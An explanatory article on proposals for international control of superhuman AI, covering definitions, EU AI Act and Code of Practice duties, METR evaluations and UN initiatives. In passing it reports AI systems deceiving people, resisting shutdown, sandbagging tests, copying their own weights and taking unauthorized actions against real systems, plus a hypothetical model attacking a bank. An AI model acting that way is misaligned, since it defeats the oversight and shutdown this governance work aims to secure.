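# International control of general superhuman AI: what the United Nations, governments and companies could each do

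## What would be controlled, and who makes the rules

International control of general superhuman AI refers to proposals for international rules on AI systems that would outperform people at most intellectual work. Nobody has yet shown that such a system exists. The proposals differ over whether the United Nations, governments or AI companies should write the rules, and over how strict the rules should be, from common testing methods to a ban. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for one institution to do everything had faded within a year because the problems were too varied and the major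 powers too divided.

### Narrow, general and superhuman

Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would roughly match people across most intellectual tasks. General superhuman AI, usually called superintelligence, would outperform people on most such tasks. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a briefing for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, put the three in that order and divided AGI into stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses people in diverse cognitive tasks, and he noted that some people think it has already arrived. Middle AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself, which he thought possible within two to five years. In the last stage, AGI becomes a superintelligence beyond human control. The two-to-five-year estimate is one man's forecast from a slide. His definition of the last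 stage also includes loss of control, which needs a separate argument, since a system could in principle outperform people and still do what they ask.

The definition of superintelligence determines which systems a rule covers. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar introduced bills to outlaw it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This definition includes AGI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House bill as covering systems that surpass people across most fields. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), scientists use the word more strictly still, for a system that beats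 people at every conceivable task. A ban using the first definition would apply once AI matched people across a broad range of domains, while one using the last might never apply, because a system could be far ahead of people in hacking and biology and still be bad at something else. Sanders and Casar partly address this with a second test, which also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however broad or narrow its other skills. Testing for that ability would be much harder than comparing exam scores.

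### "Super intelligence" in American documents

US government texts from the autumn of 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not just superhuman AI. Donald Trump announced the change of term to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, and a State Department official then told diplomats to change every reference, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* An executive order of 29 September, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as whatever an existing statute already calls AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that statute as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which would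 seem to include a program that recommends films.

The order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition. The White House does not have to publish the proposal, and only Congress can enact it. Trump has since said that the US financial regulator will make the term mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) says this would probably face legal challenges on free-speech grounds.

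Politicians in Washington use nearly the same word for AI in general, which the president wants to speed up, and for hypothetical superhuman systems, which some legislators want to forbid. After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting SI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue and the channel both concern AI in general, and neither is evidence that the two governments have agreed anything about superhuman systems. Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" in the older sense, to mean superhuman systems.

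### From chips to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one starts with chips, specialised processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Few firms can design the best chips and fewer can manufacture them, so a government can control their export or require a record of each sale. The developer, or a cloud company that rents capacity to it, then installs many thousands of these chips in a data centre. The data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town, and an authority could register or inspect it.

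The next stage is the training run, in which the chips process huge quantities of text and other data, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the model at each step to improve its predictions. Developers then train the model further on graded tasks and on examples of the behaviour they want. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Legislators can require notice, a risk assessment or a licence before a run starts, and can use compute to decide which runs the rules cover, as the House bill does with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

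The training run produces the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so rules at this stage deal with theft and copying. The developer may then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor what customers do and cut them off, or it may publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter such an open-weight model, and no authority can recall it, so a government has to do any checks before the weights are published.

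There is also a period between the completion of a model's weights and its release when only the developer's staff use it. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reported that unreleased models were speeding up research inside their developer, Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A rule that applied only from release would not have covered those models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for US legislation. Under the outline, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model and again before they use it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests.

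### How near it is

AI that helps to build better AI might quickly turn rough parity into superiority. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data and let them interview staff. According to a passage quoted by The Indian Express, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. A rule based only on compute would therefore miss the change.

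On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published a wider survey of public models on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

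Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even this picture overstates what AI can do. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that the real research tasks AI can finish are much shorter than benchmarks imply, and that at OpenAI their length grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predict. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less of it, so his findings and METR's could both be right. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interpreted METR's report as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. AI already speeds up AI research under human direction, but people who have seen some of the data disagree about how far it is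 from doing that research alone.

### How international rules arise

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. After governments negotiate and sign a treaty, each state ratifies it under its own constitution, which in the United States requires the approval of two thirds of the senators present. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2024 that treaties would be impossible for many AI questions in the short and medium term, and expected governments to begin with declarations. Because declarations have no legal force, governments can agree on them quickly, as they did with the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but they can also ignore them.

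Engineers, companies and officials write technical standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counted 117 standards related to AI by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, and found that the standards bodies had not agreed on definitions of safety, fairness or transparency. A treaty that said only "the system must be safe" therefore could not rely on technical standards for an agreed definition of safety.

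In the UN General Assembly, every member has one vote, and resolutions to states are recommendations. The Assembly passed two on AI in 2024, one on safe and trustworthy systems and one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The Security Council can bind every UN member, including those that disagree. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it.

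The Council is therefore the only body on this list that can bind an unwilling state, but either of the two leading AI powers can block it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council on 23 September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq. While this remains American policy, the Council will not be able to impose a binding global rule.

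### What each rule-maker can do

The UN can bring every country into the discussion. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries, all of them rich, took part in every one, while 118 took part in none. But the UN has almost no chips or engineers of its own, and no police, so its members have to carry out whatever they agree on themselves.

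Governments can compel companies to hand over documents, fine them or close their data centres, and the Sanders and Casar bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. Governments' power stops at their borders, except through trade, and they may not want to use it. In June 2026 the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credited the American lead in part to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The same order rules out compulsory licensing before a model's release, as The Standard notes.

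Companies have the systems and know how they work, but no company can impose rules on its competitors. McCandlish conceded that outsiders struggle to judge the speed of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading developers. METR saw as much as it did because Anthropic invited it in, and even then the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason may well be sincere, but it still leaves a government or a UN agency dependent on the companies for the facts it would need to regulate them.

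### Rules for building and rules for use

A development guideline concerns how a model is trained, tested, secured and released. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that the leaders of six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, contains several such guidelines. Under it, companies should monitor what their frontier models can do during training and deployment, check whether the models behave as intended, and commission outside assessments, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). A use standard concerns what people may do with a finished model and under what supervision. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that read emotions in workplaces and schools, however their models were trained.

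Development guidelines apply to a small number of developers, while use standards apply to anyone who runs a model. Some rules restrict use in order to slow development. For example, Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. For general superhuman AI, development guidelines probably matter more, because a use standard works only if people can still stop a system that violates it.

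The proposals differ most over who should set and enforce the rules, and there are five main positions. Supporters of a United Nations framework want a convention open to every state, perhaps with an agency to run it. Others would begin with a group of willing states that adopt common standards and enforce them through their own laws and markets. Those who think the systems are too dangerous to build want a treaty that halts or limits their development. Advocates of national regulation would have each government make its own rules and address dangers that cross borders through talks between rivals, above all the United States and China. A fifth group would leave the standards to the companies, arguing that they understand the systems best and can change their practices fastest.

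## What development guidelines and use standards require

Most proposals for rules on building powerful AI would require the developer of any model above a threshold to assess its risks, test it before release, let independent evaluators test it, protect its weights, keep a means of shutting it down and report serious incidents. Standards for using AI have less in common with one another, and some are older than the technology.

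Four existing texts cover most of the development duties. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary list of eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hiroshima Process as the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by what systems can do. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are also voluntary. The sixteen companies that first signed them included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the Gulf, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The European Union's AI Act is law, and its duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies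 may sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission released it in July 2025.

### Risk assessment at a threshold

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 29 days to do that many. The Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. A provider can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

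Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it is a much weaker guide to what the finished model can do. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets out the assessment duty in one sentence: providers must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned this into a procedure. A company that signs examines at least four dangers:

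- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

For each danger, the company writes scenarios, gathers evidence and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the model with risk tiers it has already defined, mainly by capability. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so the company has to describe in advance what a more dangerous model would look like. It adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

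The company defines the tiers and also decides what is acceptable, so two companies could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The Seoul commitments have the same weakness. The law firm Freshfields summarises them as a promise to publish the thresholds at which risks would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep the risks below them. Most of the resulting frameworks were too vague to predict what a company would do, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). At the Seoul summit, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records. Shared thresholds would make companies' decisions comparable, but governments would first have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

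### Testing before release

A safety test has to find the worst a model can do, which is harder than measuring its usual performance. The Code by Samwald and colleagues requires testers to use at least as much skill to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. Testers must also guard against a model that notices the test and deliberately underperforms. They get a version of the model with few or no safety restraints, if one exists. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, which seems short given the pace at which people discover new uses for a model after its release.

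Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, who have no financial or managerial dependence on the company. A company can skip this step if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and still finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

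The company sends its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. The company notifies the Office, but the Office has no period in which to approve or refuse the release. However, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.

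### Protecting the weights

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, which would defeat most of the other duties. Under the Code, signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, and run background checks on staff with access. They also limit how fast data can leave the system and isolate the model from that system, because the Code treats an AI model that copies its own weights as an insider threat.

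Every signatory to the Code must plan for an outside attacker, which Samwald and colleagues define as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. A national intelligence service can spend far more, and the Code covers an attacker of that kind only if the developer includes it among the threats it expects. A developer of general superhuman AI would surely have to include it. The security duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because a thief could download the better model instead.

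### Shutting a model down

The Code includes the inability to "shut down a model" in its definition of loss of control, so signatories have to assess and reduce that risk. It does not prescribe a particular off switch or a shutdown drill. To stop a model, the developer has to end every running copy, revoke the model's access to outside systems and know where all the weights are, which is impossible once the weights have been published.

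Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 93*. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A withdrawal takes the model off the European market, but the developer could keep running it elsewhere.

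In November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, proposed that her government buy AI systems only if it can stop using them whenever it chooses, according to the newspaper Berliner Zeitung. This condition would protect Barbados from systems it buys, but not from a model that somebody runs from another country.

### Reporting incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Samwald and colleagues specify deadlines. A first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape of a model's weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Infrastructure presumably has the shortest deadline because the damage can still be spreading while officials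 read the report. Each period begins when the provider learns that its model was involved, so the provider must also monitor how people use the model. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

A near miss alone does not trigger a deadline for reporting an incident. If a model tried to copy its weights to an outside server and failed, the company would have to account for the attempt in its own risk assessment and might have to update its report on the model, but it would not have to file an incident report. This may be the most serious omission for general superhuman AI, because near misses could be the only warnings people get.

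### Which texts bind, and whom

Under Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The July 2026 amendments left the main duties for these models generally unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it, and its safety chapter applies only to the few with the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* notes. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

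| Duty | EU AI Act (binding) | EU Code (signatories) | Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Hiroshima code (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Company sets measurable tiers | Company sets "intolerable" thresholds | Throughout the model's life, no threshold |
| Testing | Must include adversarial tests | Full assessment before market release | Before deployment, and before or during training as appropriate | Before and during deployment |
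| Independent evaluation | Commission may evaluate | Yes, with two exceptions | Company considers outside results as appropriate | Recommends external testing |
| Protection of weights | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Detailed measures | General promise to invest in security | General security controls |
| Shutdown | Commission may request withdrawal | No set mechanism | No set mechanism | No set mechanism |
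| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 2 to 15 days | No deadline | Sharing of information, no deadline |

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code might shape expectations for frontier AI well beyond Europe, but so far other legislatures have not copied it. Schwab and colleagues examined rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and apart from the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The Code could still spread if companies choose to follow it outside Europe. Its measures mostly concern the model rather than paperwork, so a developer may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make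 a separate model for Europe.

### Standards for use

The texts above largely do not cover military use. Schwab and colleagues point out that the AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Other agreements therefore have to cover them. A US-led political declaration of 2023 calls for armed forces to use AI within a responsible human chain of command, but neither China nor Russia joined it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi have since reached a separate understanding on military decisions.

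Human command can mean that an officer approves every strike, watches a system that strikes unless the officer cancels, or sets a mission and leaves the rest to the machine. Even the strictest of these may fail, because an officer with ten seconds to judge a computer's recommendation will probably accept it. A useful standard would therefore specify how much time and information the officer must have.

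Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. Shortly before the UN-backed AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, they extended the talks only to 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a ban. A ban would still not cover systems that plan a campaign or choose targets for a human crew to attack, and general superhuman AI might matter most in these roles.

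The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already sets the use standard for biological weapons. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile them by any method, including with the help of AI. The convention has no inspectorate, and terrorists will ignore it, so practical protection comes mostly from development guidelines. These require a company to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and to restrict that ability before release.

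The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle, and that people have a remedy when a system violates their rights. Each state may apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or choose other suitable measures. The convention exempts national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use.

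Schwab and colleagues call the convention the only binding international treaty on AI, but they find in it no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models, so the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed it took on no such duty. Its definition covers AI systems in general, and its risk rules address those systems rather than what a frontier model can do. The convention would still apply to a ministry that used a frontier model to decide who receives welfare payments.

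Use standards apply to whoever runs an AI system, including a ministry, army or hospital that has never trained a model. A government with no frontier developer on its territory cannot license training, but it can set rules for how its own police, banks and ministries use the trained models, including open-weight ones. Outside the EU, the rules that Schwab and colleagues identified apply mostly to organisations that deploy or buy AI, online platforms, and firms that regulators already supervised for other reasons.

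### From training to harm abroad

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to sell it in Europe. The developer has signed the Code and the Seoul commitments. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold.

For three months after training ends, only the developer's own staff use the model, to speed up their research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, broadly when it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) covers where the line falls. Using the model for research on the next one may well not count, which would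 leave the first gap in the Act's coverage. The Code commits the developer to lighter tests during this period, and to the full assessment only before the model goes on sale.

The developer then does the full assessment. It finds that the model can break into poorly defended networks, adds filters and monitoring, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators are less sure. The developer must explain how their views informed its decision, but it does not have to follow them. It secures the weights, sends its report to the AI Office and releases the model the same day.

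A month later, a customer outside Europe uses the model to attack a bank in Barbados, and payments on the island stop. The developer must tell the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities in the EU within five days if this is a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two if it counts as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. None of the four development texts requires anyone to tell Barbados. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called for states to report serious incidents across borders, a call Berliner Zeitung also describes. Such reporting would address this gap.

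The Commission could open its own evaluation. It could then demand safety measures only if there were a serious concern about systemic risk "at Union level", and an attack on one Caribbean bank might not meet that test. None of the four texts provides compensation for the bank, although Mottley thinks the AI company should pay it in such a case. The customer has probably broken a law against hacking, but he can be prosecuted only if the police find him and his government hands him over. If the developer had never offered the model in Europe, the AI Act would not have applied, and the developer's remaining duties would have come from its own country's laws and its voluntary promises.

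Suppose instead that the model attacked the bank by itself during the three months of internal use, with no customer involved. A rule against using AI for bank robbery would not have helped, because nobody told the model to rob a bank. This scenario is plausible. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

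Only duties on the developer could have prevented the attack: isolating the model, testing it before staff began to use it, and having a reliable way to stop it. The Code includes some of these duties for companies that sign it, and Amodei's outline would require risk assessment before internal use in the United States. The AI Act concentrates on models that reach the market, but a system more capable than its testers could do its worst damage before release.

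## The case for a United Nations framework or agency

A powerful AI system can harm any country with an internet connection, but few countries have a say in how developers build one. Barbados had no part in writing the duties that failed to protect its bank in the example above, and supporters of a United Nations framework think most of the world is in the same position. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven AI initiatives and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Those countries include 48 of the 54 members of the UN's African group and none of the Western group. The journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said at a UN briefing in July 2026 that the United States alone had 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters.

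Besides making the case for fairness, the advisory body thought that rules have to cover the whole world to work at all. If one country tightens its rules, developers have a reason to build elsewhere. An AI system may also first misbehave in a country where its developer has no office, and if nobody there can recognise or report the problem, the developer's own government will find out late. It is therefore in rich countries' own interest that poor countries can detect these problems.

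Who writes the rules also affects who would accept them. If the states that already have the most powerful technology in the world wrote the limits on it, everyone else would see those limits as a way for these states to keep it for themselves. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world.

### An agency on the nuclear model

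The idea of a UN-style agency for AI is older than ChatGPT. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) sketched an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He drew a lesson from the failure of an earlier plan for atomic power. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed giving an international body exclusive control of it, from the raw materials to the power plants, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower proposed spreading the technology instead. States would get help with its peaceful uses if they gave up seeking a bomb, and an agency would check that they did.

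Chesterman wanted a similar bargain for AI. Industry would go on writing most technical standards, since it can do so faster than legislators. States would agree to ban a few things outright, and he thought the obvious candidates were weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. Governments would enforce the bans through their own laws, and the agency would coordinate them. Countries without advanced AI would share in its benefits, and the leading countries would get some protection for when the others caught up.

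He also suggested a red line that would have helped Barbados. It would require every AI system's conduct to be traceable to a person or organisation with a presence in at least one state, so there would always be somebody to hold responsible.

The bargain is probably harder to make for AI than it was for nuclear power. In the 1950s governments controlled most nuclear technology and could offer it to others. Now companies own the best AI models, and anyone can download a capable open-weight model without promising anything. An agency could still offer computing power, training and perhaps supervised access to frontier models. The UN's later proposals include the first two, but apparently don't require a promise in return.

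### The advisory body's plan

In 2024 the UN's own advisory body asked for much less than Chesterman had. It recommended an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year, and an exchange where standards bodies would keep a common register of definitions and tests. It also recommended a network and a fund to help poorer countries, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate them. States would voluntarily tell one another about serious AI incidents. The body discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one.

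The plan is based on the idea that governments can agree on rules more easily once they agree on facts. Scientists would establish what AI can do, and governments would then discuss their findings, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change informs the UN climate conferences. A common register of tests would let an official in Nairobi understand a result from London. This is sensible, but the climate comparison should worry supporters a little. Chesterman observed that global action is easiest when the goal is narrow and shared, and he contrasted saving the ozone layer with the much harder problem of climate change. AI as a whole affects nearly everything, as climate policy does. An agreement to keep superhuman systems under human control would be closer to the ozone case, at least in scope.

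### The report to the Council of Presidents

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, asked nine experts to study AGI rather than AI in general, and they reported in 2025. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists the panel's members, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Lan Xue from China. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, was the chair. The panel warned that AGI could arrive within the decade, while national and international institutions would take years to set up. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on David Wood's blog dw2, reproduces the panel's four proposals at length.

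The first of the four was a global observatory that would follow research relevant to AGI and warn governments early. The most useful evidence is inside the companies, which makes this harder than it sounds. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic because the company gave it access. An observatory that read only published papers would have learned of the acceleration later, if at all.

The second was an international certification system. The panel's chairman explains in his slides for Glenn, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, that certifiers would verify that a system shares human values, stays under control and does not deceive people. Nobody knows how to establish any of this reliably. The experts themselves wrote that the leading developers have "no viable proposal so far" for preventing loss of control with high confidence. Certifiers could honestly attest to how well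 a company protects its weights or how thoroughly it has tested a model. Certifying the model's intentions might do harm by persuading governments that a dangerous system was safe.

The third was a framework convention, a treaty in which states first agree on aims and procedures and then add stricter protocols as they learn more. The ozone agreements followed this pattern. A convention in 1985 imposed few duties, and a protocol two years later set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. For AGI, the convention would sort systems into tiers of risk, with responses rising from common standards to licences and, for more dangerous research, joint international facilities. It would also set red lines or tripwires on development. States can strengthen such a convention over time, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but those that dislike the stronger protocols can decline to join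 them.

The last proposal was for a quick study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible. The experts mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model but thought AGI would be far more complex to govern.

The former presidents have prestige but no formal power over the Assembly. They submitted the report to its president, and Glenn writes that it came up at a dinner for the president's successor, Annalena Baerbock, along with UN reform and the choice of the next Secretary-General. Wood, who supports the proposals, doubts that the Assembly will ever give the subject enough attention.

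### Glenn's wider study

Glenn has also published a book-length study of how to govern AGI, which he summarises in *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (Club of Rome, 2025). He first collected answers to 22 questions from 55 experts, including Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and had Anthropic's model Claude answer the same questions for comparison. A panel of diplomats, international lawyers, philosophers, scientists and others from 47 countries then assessed five models of global governance and 40 possible regulations.

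Glenn divided the 40 regulations among developers, governments, users and the UN, so he doesn't expect an international agency to do everything. He wants national parliaments to start on licensing systems for AGI while the General Assembly works towards an agency, and he wants all of it done within three years. His article ends with the same four proposals that went to the Council of Presidents.

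The study collects informed opinions about institutions that nobody has built. It can show which rules experts from many countries prefer, but that is weak evidence that governments would adopt those rules or that AGI developers would obey them. Glenn also writes that humanity's loss of control is "inevitable" without national and international regulation. A survey of opinion can't establish that, and some of the researchers who worry most about loss of control would give a probability instead.

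### What the UN has set up

The UN has so far built the least controversial parts of the advisory body's plan. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from 37 countries, started work in February 2026. The panel wrote a preliminary report in about a month and a half and released it at the beginning of July. It reported that the best AI score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It also reported that AI systems in laboratories had deceived people and resisted being shut down. Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, said there was still no known technical guarantee that AI would follow instructions or laws.

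Ressa described these findings as the minimum on which all 40 members could agree. This makes the report cautious, and it was slightly out of date when it came out because its figures stopped in May. But a government that dislikes the findings will have more trouble dismissing a report by 40 scientists from every region than one from a single American laboratory.

The panel makes no policy recommendations. When a reporter asked why it hadn't proposed an international body to check new models before release, Bengio said recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Governments were supposed to take the next step at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July.

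Nearly 4,000 people joined the Dialogue, its Estonian co-chair said in *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion of AI before. He asked them for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking their risks. The Estonian co-chair had the more modest aim of understanding countries' differences and finding areas where they agreed. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to a United Nations page on the Geneva meeting. That leaves ten months between sessions, although the advisory body had wanted two sessions a year.

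### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The official text lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Press counts vary, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa signed, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The list stayed open and had grown to 32 states by the Bridgetown summit in November, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

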